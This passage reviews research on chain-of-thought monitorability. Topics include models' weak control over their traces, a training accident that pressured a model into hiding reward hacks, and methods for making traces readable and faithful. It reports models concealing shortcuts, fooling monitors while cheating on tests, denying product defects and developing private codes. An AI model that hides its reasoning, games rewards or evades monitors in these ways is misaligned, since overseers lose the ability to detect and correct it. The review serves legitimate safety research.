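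OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair a standard test question with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or end every sentence with a given word. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time. Models were better at following instructions in their final output than in their traces.

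Controllability fell when problems were harder and when models reasoned for longer. We would expect this if models have less freedom over their wording when they depend more on the trace.

But a model's need for its trace can't fully explain the low score. Writing a sum in lowercase doesn't change the sum, so a model that can't keep to lowercase is probably following a habit. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* also cites two studies in which fine-tuning on instructions about the trace made models more controllable, so part of the low score may reflect a lack of such training. The March paper says the cause isn't well understood. A more direct test of the legibility tax would compare a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the instruction, after training the model enough that it complies easily.

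In work from March, the controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, however, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* adds that the increase occurred in Astra-class models, and that student models became more controllable after fine-tuning on traces from a more controllable teacher. The two results are compatible, since a small model trained only on mathematics may learn very different habits from a large one trained on many kinds of task, but the November result is the better guide to current models.

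Controllability also differs between developers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a controllability test than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

OpenAI acknowledges that controllability and capability without a trace are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Some control is still useful for readability, since a French reader benefits from a model that can write its trace in plain French on request.

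*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) separates these kinds of control. Across twelve models, those better at changing a trace's style or adding to it were mostly easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor. With so few models, these correlations may partly reflect general ability, but they suggest that a model can learn to write clearly on request without becoming harder to monitor.

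The effect of training can still be hard to predict. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less*, training models to adopt a persona made them harder to monitor, although the training looked harmless and didn't teach them to conceal anything. Prompting them to be transparent was one of the remedies that helped.

### The Gemini 4 Argon accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, putting pressure on what the trace admitted. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model.

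Cheng quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61% in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table combines these figures. It starts from an arbitrary 100 shortcuts and is based on the assumption that shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did.

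| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% fall would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, or no longer discussing shortcuts it didn't take. Someone who saw only the 61% figure might have thought the penalty was working.

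The accident also reduced how much even an ideal observer could learn from the trace. An observer that caught every shortcut mentioned in the trace, missed all the others and raised no false alarms would have scored 0.89 on OpenAI's g-mean² at the start and 0.64 at the end. The trace remained useful because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the trace was no longer visible during grading. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first. However, the fall was observed in only one small run, and the 26% figure depends on features that only tend to accompany shortcuts.

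Other companies have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the danger deliberately in 2025. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for what its trace reveals can lead it to reveal less while it continues to misbehave.

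### Clear wording and acceptable content

The penalty in the Argon accident was for shortcuts, not unclear wording, so the accident isn't an example of a legibility tax. A trace can be written in clear English and still leave out a shortcut. In principle, a reward for clear wording wouldn't penalize a model for admitting a shortcut, because a trace that plainly describes copying an answer key would still earn full marks for clarity.

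In practice, rewards for clarity can be hard to separate from rewards for acceptable content. A person or model that grades traces for clarity may also prefer those that sound competent and well behaved, and so unintentionally reward acceptable content. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak lists training traces "to look nice" among the pressures that could make them harder to monitor.

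The rewards in earlier experiments carry this risk to different degrees. DeepSeek's language reward only counts words in the right language, so an admission in that language scores as well as any other text. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded traces that led other models to the same answer, which favours a persuasive argument whether or not it was the model's real reason. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions for convincing a verifier, and an admission of guessing would presumably make a solution less convincing. Bakker and Anwar's reward for informative traces does not use a monitor's verdict, partly to avoid this risk.

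Before using a clarity grader in training, developers could test it on pairs of equally well-written traces that differ only in whether the model admits to a shortcut. If the grader consistently gives lower scores to the traces with the admission, training on its scores would put some of the same pressure on the model as Google's accidental penalty did.

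## Can reasoning be made readable and faithful without losing accuracy?

Rewarding clear traces can lower a model's accuracy or teach it to leave things out. To avoid this, researchers have tried writing a separate text for readers, rewarding traces for being informative, letting the model write more, and having a program compute the answer from the trace. Two of these methods kept accuracy within about a point of the original model's or improved it. But no experiment has yet shown both that people can read the resulting text and that it reflects how the model solves hard problems.

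### Solve first, rewrite afterwards

In the original prover-verifier game, one model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee's decoupled version splits these tasks between two models, a solver and a translator.

1. They train the solver, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, for right answers alone and then stop changing it.
2. They collect 16 of its solutions to each of about 16,000 grade-school problems from a dataset called GSM8K-Aug. They use half the problems to train the translator and half to train the verifier.
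3. They train the verifier, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, to estimate the chance that a solution is right. It sees translations from every round so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before.
4. They train the translator in two roles. In the "faithful" role, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it sees the correct answer and has to convince the verifier of a different one.
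5. They reset the translator and the verifier to their original weights and repeat, for eight rounds.

Kim and Lee prove that this game has a stable outcome exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution. Even under these conditions, the solver's answer can be wrong.

On the 1,024 test problems, adding the translator lowered the score from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's rerun of the original game scored 22.3%, but this is a less reliable comparison because they changed several details. They gave the sneaky prover the right answer, rescaled the verifier's scores, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The original procedure might have given a different score with the same models.

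The prompt instructs the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. If the solver guessed its answer, a neat derivation of that answer would still count as faithful.

One of the paper's samples casts doubt on whether the translations are easier to check. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver works out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translator's version from round 8 gets to 126, leaves out the addition, and gives 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator's version from the same round has the same two steps as the faithful one but gives 126. Because the written arithmetic is identical, a reader has to notice the missing addition and do it to tell which answer is right.

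The reward may also make the solver's mistakes harder to spot. A translation gets −2 if the verifier rates it no more convincing than the average for its group of four, even when the solver's answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the translation is more convincing than average, the penalty is the number of standard deviations above average, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four. The best-rewarded translation of a wrong answer is therefore slightly more convincing than average. This matters a lot because the solver is wrong 43% of the time.

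The experiment had no human readers and used small, old models. The verifier was about a fifth of the translator's size, a much narrower gap than in the original game. Legibility improved little with a verifier a third as large. The result is good evidence that rewriting can leave accuracy almost unchanged, but weak evidence that it makes hard solutions checkable.

### Show a summary and keep the trace

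Developers already use a simpler form of this separation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that these open-weight models provide their full reasoning traces. The accompanying developer notes, *gpt-oss*, recommend using the traces to find faults but say they are "not intended to be shown to end users". An app can show its users a summary while a monitor reads the original.

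Summarising a finished trace can't make the answer less accurate, because the model has already worked it out. The original trace also stays intact for anyone who has access to it. But users can't see what the summary omits, and the summary could contradict the answer, as one of the explanations in Bhambri and colleagues' study did.

Developers could measure how much a summary loses by giving one group of monitors the full traces and another the summaries, on tasks where the model sometimes takes shortcuts. If the monitors with summaries caught far fewer shortcuts, the summaries would be readable but unsuitable for oversight. The same test would work for Kim and Lee's translations.

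Keeping the texts separate may not fully protect the trace if the same model writes both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training can change a trace even when the grader sees only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking traces. And because the trace comes before the output, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

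The same paper introduces two countermeasures, which together improved the balance between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. Kim and Lee's design avoids the problem while one model learns to write for readers, because the solver stays fixed during that stage. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a more general approach, a framework for predicting which rewards will make traces harder to monitor, so that developers can avoid those rewards where possible.

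### Reward traces for being informative

Bakker and Anwar's reward for informative traces measures how much a trace helps predict the model's own output. For each question *x*, the model writes *n* traces *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for attempt *i* is:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = (1 ÷ length of *o<sub>i</sub>*) × [log *π*(*o<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *z<sub>i</sub>*) − log((1/*n*) × Σ<sub>k</sub> *π*(*o<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *z<sub>k</sub>*))]

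Here *π* is the probability the model assigns to an output given a question and trace. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for the same question. The reward's average over many attempts estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and one ends in "39". If the probability of 39 is 0.9 after that attempt's trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, which could happen because the model ignores its traces or because all four correctly lead to 39. The model therefore learns most from questions where its outputs vary.

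Nothing in this formula rewards right answers, so a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer can score just as well. Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards:

- They cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of traces in each group all earn the same. Training then concentrates on the least informative ones.
- They limit how far the model's outputs after a given trace can move from those of the original model. They measure the change with a χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the relative change in each output's probability. This makes it costly for the model to give familiar traces new, private meanings.

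They tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. The table shows results before and after the extra training.

| Model | What had degraded its traces | Effect on the task | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | A penalty for long answers | AIME accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2% | Regained 56% of the monitorability score it had lost on GPQA |
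| Qwen2.5-7B | A reward for fooling a monitor while cheating on coding tests | Right code rose from 11.2% to 48.6% | The monitor caught 37.4% of cheating, up from 1.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Training documents about hiding product defects and avoiding a monitor | Disclosure of defects rose from 17.3% to 74.6% | The monitor caught 93.1% of false denials, up from 39.5% |

Most of these repairs were incomplete. The customer-support model in the last row still denied defects in 24.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% before it was trained to hide them.

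The coding result suggests that the traces affected what the model did. When Bakker and Anwar gave the repaired model's traces to the cheating model, it wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The improvement therefore came mainly from writing different traces. Training largely replaced the cheating, rather than making the traces describe it faithfully.

Removing the limit on output changes made the coding model easier to monitor but less useful. The monitor caught 54.5% of cheating and wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts, for a g-mean² of 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the full method. But the model wrote correct code only 20.7% of the time, less than half as often as with the full method. The 20.7% is an average of three runs with very different results, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

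The better test of whether informative traces reduce accuracy uses the undegraded gpt-oss-120B. Bakker and Anwar measured accuracy in percent, under the looser of their two limits on output changes.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, then mutual-information training | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Shortened traces | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Shortened traces, then mutual-information training | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

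The original model lost no measurable accuracy. Its apparent gain on AIME could easily be due to chance, because the test has only 60 problems. A language model had already rated the original traces about 3.8 out of 4 for monitorability on GPQA, so the training may have preserved accuracy partly because it had little to fix.

It is less certain how much monitorability the method restores. The shortened traces have a GPQA score of 3.480 before the extra training (in the paper's main text) and 3.465 afterwards (in an appendix table), which would mean no improvement. However, the scores may come from separate gradings, so comparing them directly is risky.

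### When the reward is part of reinforcement learning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had earlier added the mutual-information reward to reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for the task and for satisfying a monitor. On the coding tests, traces from a model trained only on the task reward were clear but left out most of the reasoning a reader would need, scoring 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage. With all three rewards, coverage rose to 2.6 and legibility was still 3.99.

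The effect on accuracy was less consistent than in the later work. Small Qwen models could lose accuracy when the researchers combined the mutual-information reward with a reward for correct answers, though careful tuning mostly prevented this. An 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model solved fewer hard math problems than one trained for correctness.

In a separate test of gpt-oss-120B on GPQA, the model trained with the mutual-information reward scored 81.6%, compared with 91.4% for the model trained on the task. When the prompt explained the reward and how to exploit it, they scored 90.0% and 89.8%, respectively. The 9.8-point gap therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how much the method reduces accuracy.

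The same test revealed that a model could game the reward by copying the answer into the trace. At least two copies of the answer appeared in 3.8% of traces under the ordinary prompt, 26.0% under the prompt that explained the reward, and 55.1% under a prompt that said only that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The copies barely increased the estimated mutual information, but they show that a model may respond to such a reward without reasoning any more openly.

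More seriously, the reward depends on what the model can predict from its own trace, which may be more than a person can predict from it. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left out steps and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, results varied between runs. One model no longer misled the monitor, wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations. Another developed a code that the monitor couldn't follow, and its accuracy collapsed even though it had the highest mutual information of any run.

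The researchers suggest measuring the reward with another model's predictions, so that a private code would receive none. This resembles Sivakumaran and colleagues' use of listeners, and it would bring back the risk of rewarding traces that persuade the listener. The later method's limit on output changes is another defence, but it restricts only what follows a given trace and doesn't directly require traces to stay in plain language.

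### Pay in computation

Longer traces are another possible drawback, besides lower accuracy. After mutual-information training, the original gpt-oss-120B's traces on GPQA grew from an average of 70.8 sentences to 114.5, a 62% increase. Bakker and Anwar tested whether the extra text mattered by sampling answers from successively longer parts of each trace. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the large increase in length brought no clear gain.

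Writing more was more worthwhile when the model had been writing too little. The length penalty had cut the median trace in one GPQA test from 681 tokens to 230 and lowered AIME accuracy by 19 points. Mutual-information training lengthened the median trace to 311 tokens, and the extra text helped restore some of both accuracy and monitorability.

Giving a model more room to write doesn't always make its traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training with a longer context can limit gains in monitorability even when it makes the model more capable. The extra text in a longer trace may show more of the reasoning, or it may only add to what a monitor has to search.

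OpenAI's idea of replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes more raises the same question of how much computation is needed. Writing a trace takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens. By this estimate, a 10-billion-parameter model writing 4,000 tokens uses about as much computation as a 40-billion-parameter model writing 1,000. If the smaller model needs 8,000 tokens to match the larger one's accuracy, its more informative trace takes twice as much computation.

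In Kim and Lee's experiment, the translator was as large as the solver and wrote solutions of similar length, so translation may have roughly doubled the compute used for each answer. A 500-token explanation of a 20,000-token reasoning trace would add proportionally far less. Translation should therefore take a smaller share of the compute as traces grow, although the translator would still have to read the whole trace and might find a longer one harder to summarise correctly.

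Leike's measure is the extra computation a model needs to match the original model's accuracy. It would make these trade-offs comparable across studies if they also counted the computation used by any translator or repeated attempts.

### Make the trace do the work

A more radical solution is to have the model write the steps and something else work out the answer from them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early version, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model translates a question into a program in a language such as Python, and a computer runs it to get the answer. This guarantees that the answer follows from the written steps, but the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that the model can't put into symbols.

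Radhakrishnan and colleagues took a looser approach the same year. Their model split a question into simpler ones and answered them separately, so that each answer depended more on what the model had written. The model still did the reasoning for each part, so the approach was more flexible but gave a weaker guarantee of faithfulness.

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write graphs that a program can run. For the pencil problem, the graph would contain the numbers 7, 12 and 45, with instructions to multiply the first two and subtract 45 from the result. The model doesn't have to write 84 or 39, because the program calculates both.

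They first fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on example graphs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward valid graphs and, on the arithmetic tasks, also correct answers and graphs containing the same values as a reference graph. The table gives average scores in percent. "Free text" means ordinary reasoning in words.

| Test | Free text, fine-tuned | Free text, reinforcement learning | Graphs, fine-tuned | Graphs, reinforcement learning |
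|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated arithmetic problems) | 49 | 32 | 47 | 59 |
| GSM8k+ (altered grade-school problems) | 24 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | 61 | 14 | 19 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 48 | 10 | 48 | 61 |

Graph models did best on four of the five tests, but three of those wins are hard to interpret. The two proof tests require an exact match with a reference proof, and training a free-text model for right answers does little to teach it to produce one. The third test, GSM8k+, changes the meaning of the four basic arithmetic operations in each problem. The program applies the new rules for the graph models, while the free-text models have to work them out themselves.

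The 10-point gain on iGSM is more convincing, though the program does the arithmetic there too. Giving the free-text models a calculator would show how much of the gain comes from the graph format.

On MATH, models scored 42 points lower with graphs than with free-text reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems before and could reuse solutions they remembered in words. Another likely cause is that a competition problem often needs algebra or a false start before anyone knows what to calculate. The graph allows neither, so the model has to find the method before it starts writing. Letting it reason freely first would probably recover much of the loss, but then the graph might no longer show how it found the method.

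Running the graph guarantees that the answer follows from it, but not that the model used the graph to find the answer. A model that already knew the answer was 39 could write a graph for 40 − 1. The reward for matching a reference graph discourages this, but it can't establish whether the model found the answer before writing the graph.

Senatorov and colleagues tested this link by training versions of the models to write their own answer after the graph. They then edited the graph and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. After reinforcement learning, answers matched the graph both before and after the edit in 48.2% of cases on iGSM, 40.2% on MATH and 52.4% on ProofWriter. All three figures are higher than after fine-tuning alone, but nearly half the cases failed even on ProofWriter.

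On GSM8k+, none passed. When the program ran the graphs written by Qwen3-4B, 44.3% gave the right answer under the altered rules. The answers the model wrote itself were right only 0.2% of the time, but 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems. The model apparently wrote a usable graph and then recalled an answer from memory, so the trace was clear but the answer didn't come from it. Running the graph prevented the remembered answer from being used.

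Graphs were also up to six times shorter than free-text traces, so the same amount of computation allows more attempts. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8k+ from 43.9% to 47.0%. Nobody tested whether people could read the graphs, which the models write as lists of labelled data. A program could draw them in an interactive layout like the one that helped students in Zhou and colleagues' study find wrong steps.

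### What each method preserves

The accuracy changes below use different tests and baselines, so they can't rank the methods. A negative number is a loss.

| Method | What it preserves | Change in accuracy (points) | What the experiments didn't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a solver's solution (Kim and Lee) | The final answer | −0.1 | Human readers, and whether the new steps match the solver's |
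| Showing a summary (*gpt-oss*) | The original trace, for those with access | None expected | How much a monitor would miss by reading only the summary |
| Mutual-information training afterwards (Bakker and Anwar) | Roughly what the model outputs after a given trace | −0.8 to +2.9 for the original gpt-oss-120B | Human readers, and misbehaviour that arises naturally in stronger agents |
| Mutual-information reward during reinforcement learning (Anwar and colleagues) | The link between trace and output | −9.8 to +0.2 on GPQA, depending on the prompt | Human readers |
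| Running a graph (Senatorov and colleagues) | The link between written steps and answer | +10 on iGSM, −42 on MATH | Human readers, models above 4 billion parameters, and free-text models with a calculator |
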